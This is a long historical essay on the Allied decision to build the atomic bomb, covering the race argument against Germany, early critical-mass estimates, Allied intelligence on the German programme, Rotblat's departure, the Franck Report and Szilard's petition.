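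Grace concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average over the ways events might have gone, given what he knew. She adds that this may have made little difference, because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The newer work on graphite suggests that he achieved less than previously estimated, but it doesn't make his choice look worse, because in the spring of 1940 neither he nor Fermi knew how much boron was in Siemens graphite, or even in their own.

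## The case for building the bomb before Germany could

Withholding results might delay a German bomb but could not rule one out, and Szilard and others who campaigned for secrecy also wanted their own side to build a bomb first. Their reasoning, the race argument, was that a bomb could be built soon enough to affect the war, and that Germany had a head start and the physicists to make one. If only Germany had the bomb, they argued, the result would be catastrophic. They saw no protection against such a weapon except the threat of replying in kind, and they thought a country that waited for proof would start too late. They concluded that the Allies had to begin at once, even if the Allies never meant to use what they built.

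The letter that Einstein signed for Szilard in August 1939 claims much less than this. Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, called a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium almost certain in the near future, but a bomb only "conceivable – though much less certain". He imagined it arriving in a port by boat, because it might be too heavy for an aircraft. His evidence about Germany was that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and that the son of a senior German official, von Weizsäcker, belonged to a Berlin institute where physicists were repeating the American experiments. Einstein asked for someone to keep the government in touch with the physicists, for a supply of uranium ore, and for help in finding money for experiments, mostly from private donors. He did not ask for a bomb programme, and even a small chance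 of a German bomb would have justified the modest requests he made.

### Whether a bomb was feasible

In March 1940, Frisch and Peierls supplied the premise the argument had lacked, that a bomb was feasible. Most earlier discussion had concerned natural uranium, and a bomb made from it would need tons of material, if it worked at all. Frisch and Peierls instead asked how large a sphere of pure uranium-235 would have to be to sustain a chain reaction on fast neutrons.

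The technical part of *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* calculates the critical radius from the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus. Frisch and Peierls assumed that almost every hit causes fission and that each fission releases 2.3 neutrons, and found that the critical radius is 0.8 times this distance. They took the fission cross-section to be 10⁻²³ square centimetres, which makes the distance 2.6 centimetres and the radius 2.1 centimetres. A metal sphere of that size weighs about 600 grams.

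The cross-section was wrong: a 1994 note in the reprinted text calls it "a surprising slip" and gives the true value as about three times smaller. With that value, a neutron would travel three times as far. Because mass grows with the cube of the radius, the critical mass would be about thirty times larger, or 18 kilograms instead of 600 grams. The error made the bomb look far easier to build than it was, but the main conclusion, that the critical mass was kilograms rather than tons, was still correct.

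Frisch and Peierls knew that their size estimate was their weakest point, and proposed separating a small amount of uranium-235 to check it. The MAUD Committee (1941) began, in its own words, "with more skepticism than belief" and spent the next year checking the idea. By July 1941 it had concluded that 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. The chemical company ICI estimated that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee admitted that nobody could test the principle on a small scale, since even the smallest bomb would need a critical mass.

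American scientists were more cautious at first. In May 1941 a National Academy of Sciences committee under the physicist Arthur Compton reported mainly on reactors. Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee* said that bombs could hardly be expected before 1945. The MAUD findings changed the mood in Washington. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Bush took them to Roosevelt on 9 October without waiting for Compton's latest committee to finish checking them. On 6 November that committee reported that a bomb of "superlatively destructive power" was as sure as any untried prediction can be, and guessed that a separation plant would cost $50 million to $100 million (National Academy of Sciences, 1941). By May 1942, according to Hershberg's *Conant & the Bomb*, the heads of the American research groups were telling Conant that they might have six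 bombs by July 1944.

| Date | Estimate by | Uranium-235 per bomb | Earliest date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | about 1 kg | none given; separation would take "several months" at best |
| May 1941 | Compton's committee | none given | 1945 |
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | about 11 kg | end of 1943 |
| November 1941 | National Academy of Sciences | 2 to 100 kg | late 1944 to late 1945 |
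| May 1942 | American research heads | none given | between January and July 1944 |

The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, so the least optimistic of these forecasts, from May 1941, was among the most accurate. Optimism also made the German threat look closer, because anyone who thought the Allies could have a bomb by 1943 had to assume that Germany could too.

### What the Allies knew about Germany

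The Allies had very little direct evidence that Germany was ahead. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, acknowledged that they had "no information" that anyone else had thought of a uranium-235 bomb. They thought Germany might well be developing one, since the relevant theory was in print, but that it was also "quite possible" that nobody there had connected the theory to a bomb. To find out, they suggested that the British could watch the Czechoslovak mines and German purchases of uranium abroad, and could trace Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented what Frisch and Peierls considered the best method of separating isotopes.

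The MAUD Committee also knew that Germany had gone to great trouble to get heavy water. But it had concluded that heavy water was useful mainly for processes without immediate value in war, so its best evidence of German work pointed towards reactors. It argued that the Germans might have realised the limits of heavy water too, and that its own approach would occur to "any capable physicist". Gosling writes that the committee's report also reminded American officials that fission was a German discovery, and that a large part of a Berlin institute had been working on uranium since the spring of 1940.

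In March 1942 Bush, who was in charge of the American work, told Roosevelt that they might be in a race, but that he had "no indication of the status of the enemy program" and had taken no definite steps to find out (*Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*, 1942). Two days later Roosevelt replied that time was "very much of the essence", but did not ask about Germany (*Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*, 1942).

Conant tried to fill the gap that May. As Hershberg recounts, he cited British intelligence that the Germans had seized a ton of heavy water, reports from as early as 1940 that German scientists were working on the problem, and intercepted instructions to German agents in the United States. This evidence showed that Germany was interested, but not how far it had got. To estimate its progress, Conant reasoned that the Germans had started in 1939 with the same facts as everyone else and still had plenty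 of competent scientists, so they could not be far behind and might be a year ahead.

On 22 June Compton went further in a memo to Bush. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, quotes him as warning that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the American bombs were due. Only thirteen months earlier, Compton's own committee had expected no bombs before 1945. He had no access to intelligence on the German work. He assumed that the Germans were as clever and well informed as the Americans and had started earlier.

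This was a fair assumption about German physics, and Wellerstein confirms that German scientists knew of the same possibilities. But Compton could not infer from it what the German government had decided to do with them. Conant made a similar leap when he reasoned that, since several American methods now looked likely to work, the chance of a German bomb had become "very high". Although progress in Chicago or New York was good evidence that Germany could build a bomb, it was no evidence that Germany was trying to. American fear therefore grew as the American work succeeded, and it peaked in mid-1942, just as Germany was deciding not to try to build a bomb.

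### A German monopoly and the answer to it

The race argument holds that little else would matter if Germany got the bomb first. In August 1941 Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell (the Lindemann to whom Szilard had written about secrecy in 1935), told him that it would be "unforgiveable" to let Germany get ahead and so defeat Britain "or reverse the verdict" after losing. The Churchill Archive's *Churchill and Nuclear Weapons* credits this warning with ending Churchill's doubts. Churchill told his military chiefs that he was "personally quite content with existing explosives" but would not stand in the way of improvement, and he authorised a full-scale effort. Cherwell's second point reaches further than his first, because it implies that even a Germany that was losing the war would remain dangerous until it surrendered.

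Conant's case for speed was more conditional. He thought a dozen bombs on England might make a German invasion possible, in which case three months' delay could be fatal. But if the military judged that a dozen or two bombs would only supplement other weapons, he saw much less need for haste or for "betting heavily".

The National Academy's November figures gave some support to the less alarming possibility. They implied that destroying Germany's military and industrial targets would take between one and ten tons of uranium-235. The MAUD Committee's proposed plant would produce a kilogram a day, so a single ton would take two to three years. A German plant of that size could not have quickly destroyed British industry either. A few bombs could have been decisive only by causing terror or opening the way for an invasion. But the scientists underestimated the weapon's power. The Hiroshima bomb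 exploded with the force of about 12,500 tons of TNT, seven times the MAUD figure, so the fear of a German monopoly looks better founded now than it did from the 1941 calculations.

The last premise comes from Frisch and Peierls, who argued that no shelter could protect people on a large scale and that the best reply to a German bomb would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". Since separating the uranium would take at least months, Britain could not wait to start until it knew that Germany had a bomb. They also warned that fallout would kill many civilians, which "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country". *Crucial?*, a study of Britain's part in the bomb, holds that their memorandum "essentially ruled out ever using it". That reads too much into "may", but Frisch and Peierls were clearly recommending a deterrent. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls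 memorandum* likens the idea to mutually assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side will attack if both expect to be destroyed.

Frisch and Peierls passed over the most obvious alternative, which was to find the German plant and bomb it. They thought the plant need not be large enough to attract attention. That was reasonable given their estimate of a one-pound critical mass, but the estimate was mistaken and made the bomb look easy to hide as well as easy to build. The American plants were enormous. In August 1945 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, son of the official mentioned in Einstein's letter and by then a prisoner in England, told his colleagues that even with an American-sized effort they would have failed, because the Allies would have destroyed the factories. Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* reports the remark from secret British recordings. The prisoners had reasons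 to excuse their failure, but the point is strong, since the Allies controlled the air by the time such factories could have been running.

An Allied bomb would have helped counter a German one, but nobody could be sure it would be enough, because deterrence also requires an enemy who fears retaliation. Hitler might have feared it in 1942, but a government facing total defeat would have had much less to lose. Cherwell described this situation when he wrote of Germany reversing the verdict.

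### How likely a German bomb had to be

A simple calculation shows that the race argument can hold even if a German bomb is unlikely, provided the harm from one would be great enough.

Let p be the chance that Germany gets a bomb, and H the harm if nobody can answer it. Let r be the share of that harm that a rival bomb would prevent. Finally, let C be the expected long-run harm of bringing the bomb into the world earlier than it would otherwise have come. Building first is justified if

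p × r × H > C

or, put another way, if p is greater than C / (r × H). Suppose that a rival bomb would prevent half the harm, so that r = 0.5, and that C is a twentieth of H. The threshold is then 0.05 / 0.5, or 10 per cent.

These numbers and those in the table below are invented. The table gives the threshold for other values, and "Never" means that building first fails the test even if a German bomb is certain.

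| Long-run harm C | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H/100 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| H/20 | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| H/10 | 40% | 20% | 11% |
| H/5 | 80% | 40% | 22% |
| H/2 | never | never | 56% |

The 10 per cent in the example happens to match the figure Fermi gave Rabi and Szilard in 1939, but he was estimating the chance of a chain reaction. A German bomb also required Germany to attempt one, succeed, and finish before it lost the war, so anyone who accepted Fermi's figure should have put p well below 10 per cent. By May 1942 Conant thought the chance very high. With p at 50 per cent and r at 0.5, building first passes the test if C is less than a quarter of H.

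So much depends on C, but the advocates of building wrote almost nothing about it. Frisch and Peierls mentioned civilian deaths. The MAUD Committee foresaw that the bomb would outlast the war, but counted this in the bomb's favour because the effort would not be wasted if the war ended first, since "no nation would care to risk being caught without" such a weapon. Walker's account suggests how large C might be. He finds it hard to imagine the United States spending so much without credible reports of a German project, or the Soviet Union making a comparable effort without the American bomb. On his view, without the German threat there would have been no bomb in the summer of 1945 and no arms race immediately afterwards. If he is right, C includes the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki and the added risk of nuclear war from an earlier arms race, less any lives the bombs saved by shortening the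 war. It does not include every later danger from nuclear weapons, because some country would probably have built them eventually.

Compton's memo gives a reason to lower r. If Germany was going to have bombs in 1943 and the United States only in 1944, America would have had no bomb to threaten Germany with for a year. Believing in a large German lead raises p but lowers r, because a bomb that arrives after London has been destroyed prevents much less harm. Compton's answer was to speed up the American project, which makes sense only if the lead was small enough to close.

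The formula also counts the full C when Germany succeeds, although the bomb would then have arrived early whatever the Allies did. If C counts only when Germany fails, the condition becomes p × r × H > (1 − p) × C. This barely changes the worked example, where the threshold falls from 10 per cent to about 9. But when C is half of H and r is 0.5, the original condition is never met, while the revised one is met once p exceeds 50 per cent. Whether Germany would have built the bomb anyway should therefore matter a good deal to people who think the long-run harm is very large.

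The formula omits several other things, including the resources the programme itself used. Ord points out that the money spent understates these, because top scientists were scarce and projects such as radar needed them too. Compton's committee had considered this objection in May 1941 and replied that most of the physicists on the uranium work were not qualified for important posts elsewhere in defence. Many of them were recent immigrants.

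The formula also treats building as a single decision, when the Allies could proceed by stages and stop if the results were poor. The committee proposed six months of intensive work followed by a review, and the MAUD Committee expected no very large spending until engineers had tested a model of the separation plant. These early stages could be worth paying for even when p was below the threshold for a full programme. The Allies also did not have to take p as given, since spies could have narrowed the uncertainty about it and saboteurs could have reduced it.

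There was also a reason to build the bomb that did not depend on Germany. The National Academy's November 1941 report mentions Germany as a target for American bombs but not as a rival in making them. It bases its case on the prospect that such weapons "may determine military superiority" within a few years. This argument applies no matter who else is working on the bomb, and a German defeat would not weaken it.

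### Whether the fear was convenient

The people who warned of a German bomb often wanted money for an Allied one. In his May 1941 report, Compton put the danger of falling behind another nation directly beside a request for a special appropriation if ordinary defence funds ran short. In a June 1942 memo, he used the German threat to urge faster work on the project, whose Chicago laboratory he ran. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Conant had said in September 1941 that nothing would happen "unless we get into it with everything we've got". He knew that scientists were pressing for support, and in May 1942 he admitted to Bush that without "a green light on everybody's hopes and ambitions", disappointed scientists might take their case to the public or to the country's leading physicists. He recommended continuing with all four methods of making bomb material, and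 Bush copied his views into the report that Roosevelt approved.

Wellerstein accepts that Compton's fears were self-serving but thinks they were also genuine. He considers them arguably justified until 1942, since the United States and Germany were in similar positions. Many of the earliest warnings came from refugees of Jewish descent, who had stronger reasons than research funding to fear a Nazi bomb.

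Szilard's behaviour suggests that his warnings were sincere. In *America 1938 through November 1940*, he says that he and his colleagues went to the government in 1939 for official recognition, which they hoped would bring in private money. Federal funding came up at the first meeting through "a comedy of errors", and the discussion led to a promise of $6,000. Szilard did not go on the payroll until November 1940, at $4,000 a year, a low salary that reflected the chance that the work would come to nothing. By then he had withheld his own paper on reactors and persuaded others to withhold theirs, which someone inventing a danger to advance his career would have been unlikely to do.

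But a sincere estimate can still be wrong, and people who wanted the project to grow had little incentive to look for evidence that Germany was not competing. Compton predicted in his memo that Germany would have bombs in 1943. To his credit, he also called for more intelligence on the German work, which might have removed his best argument for speed. Groves did not appoint a group to gather that intelligence until late 1943, more than a year after Roosevelt had approved the full programme.

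## The case for refusing or stopping the work

The race argument gave the Allies a reason to build a bomb only while Germany might build one. Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain fission, did not think even that was reason enough and refused to take part. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, accepted the argument and worked on the bomb for years, but left in December 1944, when he no longer believed in the German threat. James Franck and Leo Szilard, who led protests at the project's Chicago laboratory in the summer of 1945, wanted to limit how the United States used the bomb but did not ask it to stop making bombs.

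### Refusing to start

The British invited Meitner, who was living in Sweden, to join her nephew Otto Frisch at Los Alamos. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, she answered, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" The National Park Service's *Women of the Manhattan Project* dates the invitation to 1942, but Today in Science History's *Lise Meitner Quotes* gives 1943, citing Ruth Sime's biography. The later date is more likely because the British team did not leave for America until then. The physicist Max Born also refused to work on the bomb, according to Marnham's *Shadow of the Bomb*.

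Refusal on principle does not depend on intelligence about Germany, so nothing the Allies learned later could make it look mistaken. But it does not answer the race argument. If every physicist on the Allied side had refused and the Germans had not, Germany alone would have decided whether a bomb was built. One person can refuse without running that risk because others will do the work.

Some of the people who refused were in danger themselves. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, Rotblat recalls visiting his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, in Poland in August 1939. He showed Wertenstein his rough calculations for a bomb and asked whether he should work on one. Wertenstein would not decide for him but said he would not do it himself. Germany invaded Poland within weeks. Wertenstein later escaped to Budapest, where a Soviet shell killed him near the end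 of the war.

Rotblat drew the opposite conclusion from the invasion. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) reproduces the passage in which he agrees with Frisch and Peierls that the Allies needed a bomb as a deterrent. He never envisaged using one, "not even against the Germans". Someone who builds a weapon only as a deterrent has to keep asking whether the enemy is building one too.

### What the Allies knew, and when

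The intelligence group that Groves appointed in late 1943 depended heavily on the British, who had much better networks in Germany and the neutral countries. One of Britain's spies was Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist who worked for the scientific publisher Springer. By the end of 1943, Wellerstein writes, the British had concluded that the German programme was going nowhere. They could account for Heisenberg's movements all too easily, and they saw no attempt to build industry on the scale a bomb would need. They shared this conclusion with the Americans.

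In January 1944 Groves told Field Marshal John Dill, the senior British officer in Washington, that he agreed a German atomic attack was unlikely, but that the evidence for this was "indirect and negative". The Germans reportedly had enough uranium, and their scientists had taken an early interest in the problem. Groves wanted both facts "explained away" before he would disregard the danger.

The Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, seems to have changed his mind that spring about whether the United States was still racing Germany. In February he told a few members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". In June he told some of the same people that "we had been in a serious race with Germany", and that Germany had probably been ahead at the beginning. At the same meeting, Bush said the United States was probably well ahead by then because the Allies were bombing German industry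 heavily. Wellerstein points out that officials were now using the German threat to justify what they had already done.

Direct evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies to seize German papers, materials and physicists. Samuel Goudsmit, its scientific head, was a physicist who had not worked on the bomb and so could not give away its secrets if the Germans caught him. The mission reached Strasbourg on 25 November 1944 and found documents in von Weizsäcker's office. From these documents and other evidence, including tests of river water for radioactivity, Goudsmit concluded that "Germany had no atom bomb and was not likely to have one".

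Even Goudsmit wanted confirmation. A few weeks later Germany launched an offensive in the Ardennes that Allied intelligence had failed to foresee, which made people doubt other reassuring reports. The mission even had to check whether an unusually destructive V-2 rocket explosion near Antwerp had been a small nuclear blast. In March 1945 Groves wrote only that the Strasbourg papers tended to confirm that Germany was behind. He was fully satisfied that spring, after Alsos captured the unfinished reactor at Haigerloch and most of the leading physicists.

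Preston (2017) argues that the Allies did not know there was no threat until shortly before Germany surrendered, and that this uncertainty drove the effort to build a bomb first. Preston is right that the Allies were not certain until then, but people rarely wait for certainty before changing their minds, and Stimson was speaking of the race in the past tense eleven months before the surrender.

### Whether Britain knew in 1942

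Some writers think the British could have settled much earlier whether Germany would build a bomb. Watson (2018), in *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed*, claims that in mid-1942 British intelligence received five important pieces of information about Germany's aims. He says Churchill's government then knew "for well over a year" that there would be no German bomb, but let the Americans "work on in the dark".

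Lustig is more careful in *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects*. The story's main source is *The Griffin*, a 1986 book in which Arnold Kramish says that Rosbaud told his British handlers when the Germans gave up on a bomb. Lustig calls this "thinly documented", and Rosbaud's name hardly appears anywhere else. Goudsmit's papers show that he knew Rosbaud, but only from August 1945. The US government removed fifteen of their letters from a library in 1986 and put them under classification review. When Rosbaud's family sued for his file, MI6, the British intelligence service, would not say whether it had one.

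Lustig leaves the question open, and it should stay open. Rosbaud was in a position to hear of the German decision, so the story is plausible. The secrecy does not make it more plausible, since intelligence services routinely protect files of every kind. Watson's dates fit Wellerstein's account, because a British silence from mid-1942 to the end of 1943 would have lasted about eighteen months. But even with a report that the Germans had changed their minds, the British could not have been sure that Germany would have no bomb. The spy might have been wrong, or the Germans might have changed their minds again.

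Even a doubtful report of this kind could have done more good in mid-1942 than a reliable one did in January 1944, if only by making Bush ask for better intelligence. Roosevelt and Bush were then deciding how much to spend, and the big plants did not exist. Groves, who dismissed the 1944 report and would probably have dismissed a weaker one, was not yet in charge.

### From Germany to Japan

The project's leaders began considering Japan as a target long before they stopped worrying about Germany. In a 1995 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Arjun Makhijani traced the change to a meeting of the Military Policy Committee on 5 May 1943. Bush, Conant, Groves and two other officers discussed where to use the first bomb, and most seemed to favour the Japanese fleet at Truk, a harbour in the Pacific. If the bomb failed to explode there, it would sink in deep water. Groves added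 in his summary that the Japanese "would not be so apt to secure knowledge from it as would the Germans".

So the committee preferred Japan partly because it feared German physicists. It made no decision, and Makhijani calls the discussion "a blue-sky exercise", since nobody could know where the Japanese fleet would be when a bomb was ready. But he found no plans to use a bomb against Germany, even though in August 1943 the committee thought one might be ready between the autumn of 1944 and January 1945, when the Allies could expect to be fighting in Europe.

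Later that year the project chose the American B-29 to carry the bomb. Two official historians, Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, took this as a sign that Japan was already the target, because the Air Force never meant the B-29 for Europe. Makhijani adds that a modified British Lancaster could have carried the bomb but lacked the range for the Pacific. The choice of the B-29 is weak evidence that Japan was the target, because General Arnold, the head of the Air Force, insisted on an American aircraft. Wellerstein thinks the Americans could have overcome the difficulties of moving B-29s to Europe, and sees some signs that Roosevelt might have used the bomb on Germany if it had been ready in early 1945.

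The intention was clearer by September 1944, when Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in a note that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese" and did not mention using it on Germany. In April 1945 Groves told Stimson that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Groves overstated it with "always", but officials had been leaning toward Japan for nearly two years.

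Most of the scientists did not know about the 1943 discussion about targets. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Makhijani that he was "amazed" by it, since he had believed that Germany was the first target until it surrendered. Glenn Seaborg remembered believing the same in 1944.

In June 1943 Bush told Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would shift "if we had in mind use against Japan". The bomb could deter Germany without ever being used, but to be used against Japan it had to be ready before the war ended. Nobody could justify it as a reply to a Japanese bomb either, because, as Rotblat told Makhijani, the scientists never worried that Japan would have one.

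### Whether the Allies should have stopped

The case for stopping follows from the threshold calculation in "The case for building the bomb before Germany could". The chance of a German bomb was falling towards zero, while the long-run harm of an early Allied bomb was as great as before. Anyone who had supported the project only because of Germany should therefore have wanted it to stop, unless they had a new reason to continue.

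Groves replied that not finding a German programme did not prove that there was none. How much a fruitless search should reassure anyone depends on how good the search is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone in 1943 thought Germany was as likely as not to have an industrial bomb programme, and that Allied intelligence had a 90 per cent chance of detecting one if it existed. If intelligence found nothing, the estimated chance of a programme should fall from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent (0.05 / 0.55). If the chance of detection were only 50 per cent, the estimate should fall only to about 33 per cent.

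Groves, who was building Oak Ridge and Hanford, knew better than almost anyone how hard such a programme would be to hide. The Allies were photographing the Czechoslovak uranium mines from the air and measuring the heaps of waste. Wellerstein, answering a reader's comment on his article, says that one eventually "has to start imagining the Germans capable of performing miracles". Rotblat had reasoned similarly at Los Alamos. He could see how much the Americans were spending and how far they still had to go, and he doubted that Germany could build a bomb for less while losing a war. He stayed for some months anyway, because the Germans might have found a shortcut.

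Groves did have one good reason for caution. In September 1944 the Alsos mission learned that Germany had taken more than 1,000 tons of refined uranium from Belgium, and it did not find most of it until April 1945, at a plant in Stassfurt. Uranium is useless for a bomb without the plants to process it, but until the mission found it, Groves could not explain why the Germans wanted so much. His caution justified continuing to prepare an Allied bomb only until Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, but the work went on just as fast after that.

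The war with Japan is a better argument for continuing, and it does not depend on Germany. If the bomb would end that war sooner, stopping the work would mean more deaths from further fighting. Anyone who believed this in early 1945 had a serious reason to finish the bomb. But it was a reason to use a new weapon first, against a country that had nothing like it, and many of the scientists had not agreed to that when they joined. It also depended on a military forecast that the Chicago scientists questioned in June 1945. They doubted that the first few bombs would break Japan's will to fight, because ordinary bombing had already burned down much of its major cities. Officials could have weighed these arguments in late 1944, when Germany was becoming a weaker reason to continue, but there is little sign that they considered stopping.

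Makhijani thinks the project continued because it had taken so much money and scarce material that its leaders needed results. Jack Madigan, a War Department official, predicted that if it succeeded Congress would not investigate it, and that if it failed Congress would not "investigate anything else". In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, warned Roosevelt that a failed project would face "relentless investigation and criticism". This explains why officials wanted to continue, but the money already spent was not a good reason to do so, since stopping would not have recovered it. A better reason was that the remaining work would cost little because the plants already existed. But the nuclear arms race that people like Bohr feared would follow the war had not yet happened, and the Allies might still have limited it.

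### Rotblat's departure

Rotblat gave his reasons in a 1985 essay, "Leaving the Bomb Project". In *Rotblat Account*, a long extract from the essay, he says that his doubts began at a dinner in March 1944. He was staying at Los Alamos with James Chadwick, the head of the British team, when Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying each day to hold down the German army. Bohr then told him that he feared an arms race between East and West. When it became clear late that year that Germany had abandoned its project, Rotblat wrote, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be", and he asked to leave.

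Security officers showed Chadwick a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Some of its dates were easy to disprove, and the head of security conceded that it was worthless, but he still forbade Rotblat to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. The official explanation was that Rotblat was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

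Andrew Brown's biography, *Keeper of the Nuclear Conscience* (2012), casts doubt on this account. *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes a talk Brown gave about the book. Rotblat had warned that he was leaving out "extraneous personal elements" that might still be important. Brown thinks these included Rotblat's wife and family in Poland and his refusal to give up Polish citizenship. The refusal worried Groves because a foreigner might take knowledge of the bomb home. Brown also argues that Rotblat was pushed out. French scientists in the project wanted to return to Paris and see Joliot, by then a known Communist, and this caused a row between Washington and London. Chadwick could simplify his own position by removing everyone who was not British.

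Chadwick had another reason to let Rotblat go. The CERN Courier quotes Chadwick as seeing "very obvious advantages" for British nuclear physics in Rotblat's return to Liverpool. It calls the departure more complicated than the 1985 account "but no less noble".

The dates partly support Rotblat's account. He said in 1989 that Chadwick told him in October 1944 that the Germans were not working on a bomb, and that this conversation made him decide to leave. His interviewer, the historian Martin Sherwin, was surprised, because Alsos did not reach Strasbourg until late November. But the British had reached this conclusion almost a year earlier, and Chadwick had access to secret intelligence. According to Wellerstein, the row over the French scientists broke out in December. If Rotblat had already asked to leave by then, the row was not his reason for asking, though it may explain why Chadwick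 let him go.

This defence depends on Rotblat's memory, which was unreliable on details. He said he reached Los Alamos in January 1944, but Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, found his name in Groves's Washington appointment book for 25 February. In the essay, Rotblat recalled Groves saying that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, but in the interview he recalled Groves calling this one purpose. Rotblat also wrote that a box holding all his documents disappeared on the journey home, yet a large collection of his Los Alamos papers is now in an archive in Cambridge.

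The dinner story is still plausible. In 1954 Groves testified under oath that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy and had run the project on that basis. But Norris points out that Rotblat stayed for about eight months after the dinner, so the news about Germany was probably the more important cause. Rotblat probably left for the reason he gave, among others, and his superiors were probably glad to see him go. His conversion was incomplete, since Wellerstein reports that he spent several years after the war teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would join the British atomic programme.

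### Why the others stayed

Rotblat thought the scientists' most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He believed that the majority had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work. He was recalling conversations from decades earlier, and his judgment of his colleagues may be too harsh.

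It also leaves out how little the scientists knew. Groves told each of them only what the job required, and Norris says Groves tried to limit the spread of the Alsos findings so that people would keep working. Rotblat was unusual because he had heard about Germany from Chadwick and about the Soviets from Groves, and security officers then stopped him from telling anyone why he was leaving. He also felt more responsible than most, because he had proposed the bomb work at Liverpool.

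Documents from the time suggest that the Chicago scientists still feared Germany long after Strasbourg. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* that they had lived "in constant apprehension" of German achievements "to the last day of the European war". Szilard and Seaborg were on the committee that wrote the report. If scientists this senior and politically alert still feared a German bomb in April 1945, few of their juniors can have known the previous December that the reason for their work had gone. By the time they all knew, the first test was about ten weeks away.

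### Limiting use instead

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) says Franck's group formed soon after Compton brought this news to Chicago.

Franck and his colleagues thought that other countries could repeat the American work within a few years, so neither secrecy nor a monopoly of uranium would keep the United States safe. They thought that only an international agreement could do that, and that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would destroy the trust such an agreement needed. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations "on the desert or a barren island". If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States might then use the bomb with the approval of the United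 Nations and the American public.

The Franck Report made a second argument for readers who thought an agreement impossible. It argued that an arms race was then inevitable, and that the United States should delay its start as long as it could by not revealing that the bomb worked. Meanwhile the country should go on to the next stage of production, which would give it a "really substantial stockpile" in five or six years. On this view, the government should hold back the bomb's use so that the research could continue and keep America ahead, so people are wrong to cite the report as a call to restrict nuclear research.

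Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton, four scientists advising the Interim Committee, rejected the proposal. They saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

Szilard then tried to reach the president. His first draft opposed using the bomb at all, but he softened it to win signatures. He and 69 colleagues signed the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July. They accepted that atomic attacks "may very well be an effective method of warfare", but asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. Even then, they wanted him to weigh his moral responsibilities before deciding. They did not ask him to stop production.

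Szilard (1945) argued to colleagues at other sites, in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, that people were condemning ordinary Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes, and that the scientists would have less excuse than those Germans for staying silent. Many people at Oak Ridge signed before the military stopped the petition there as a security risk. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Teller not to circulate it, telling him that scientists had no business meddling in politics. Groves held on to the petition until August, and Stimson's office filed it as secret without showing it to Stimson or Truman. Many signers could not get security clearance for weapons work after the war.

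## How close Germany and Japan came to a bomb

More than three years before the war in Europe ended, the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to matter. At the end of the war, Germany's most advanced nuclear apparatus was an unfinished reactor in a wine cellar. The Chicago scientists still feared a German bomb until the last day of the war in Europe.

### The uranium project

Germany started early. After the warnings from Joos and Harteck in April 1939, Abraham Esau, head of physics at the Reich Research Council, called a meeting of experts and began collecting uranium. When war broke out in September, the army's weapons office took over the work and put Kurt Diebner, one of its own physicists, in charge. That month, Diebner and a colleague drew up a programme in which Heisenberg would work out the theory of chain reactions, Erich Bagge would test heavy water as a moderator,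 and Harteck would try to separate the isotopes (Reed 2020, *Piles of piles*).

Germany was then the only country with a military office for nuclear energy, according to Popp and de Klerk's *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (2023). But the project stayed small, with fewer than a hundred people working in 22 institutes across 12 cities. It cost about 10 million marks over the whole war. Heisenberg's reactor group at Leipzig consisted of Robert Döpel, a physicist; Döpel's wife, a lawyer; and a technician. In 1941 the armed forces drafted ten of the younger staff at the main Berlin institute, including almost all the doctoral students on the project.

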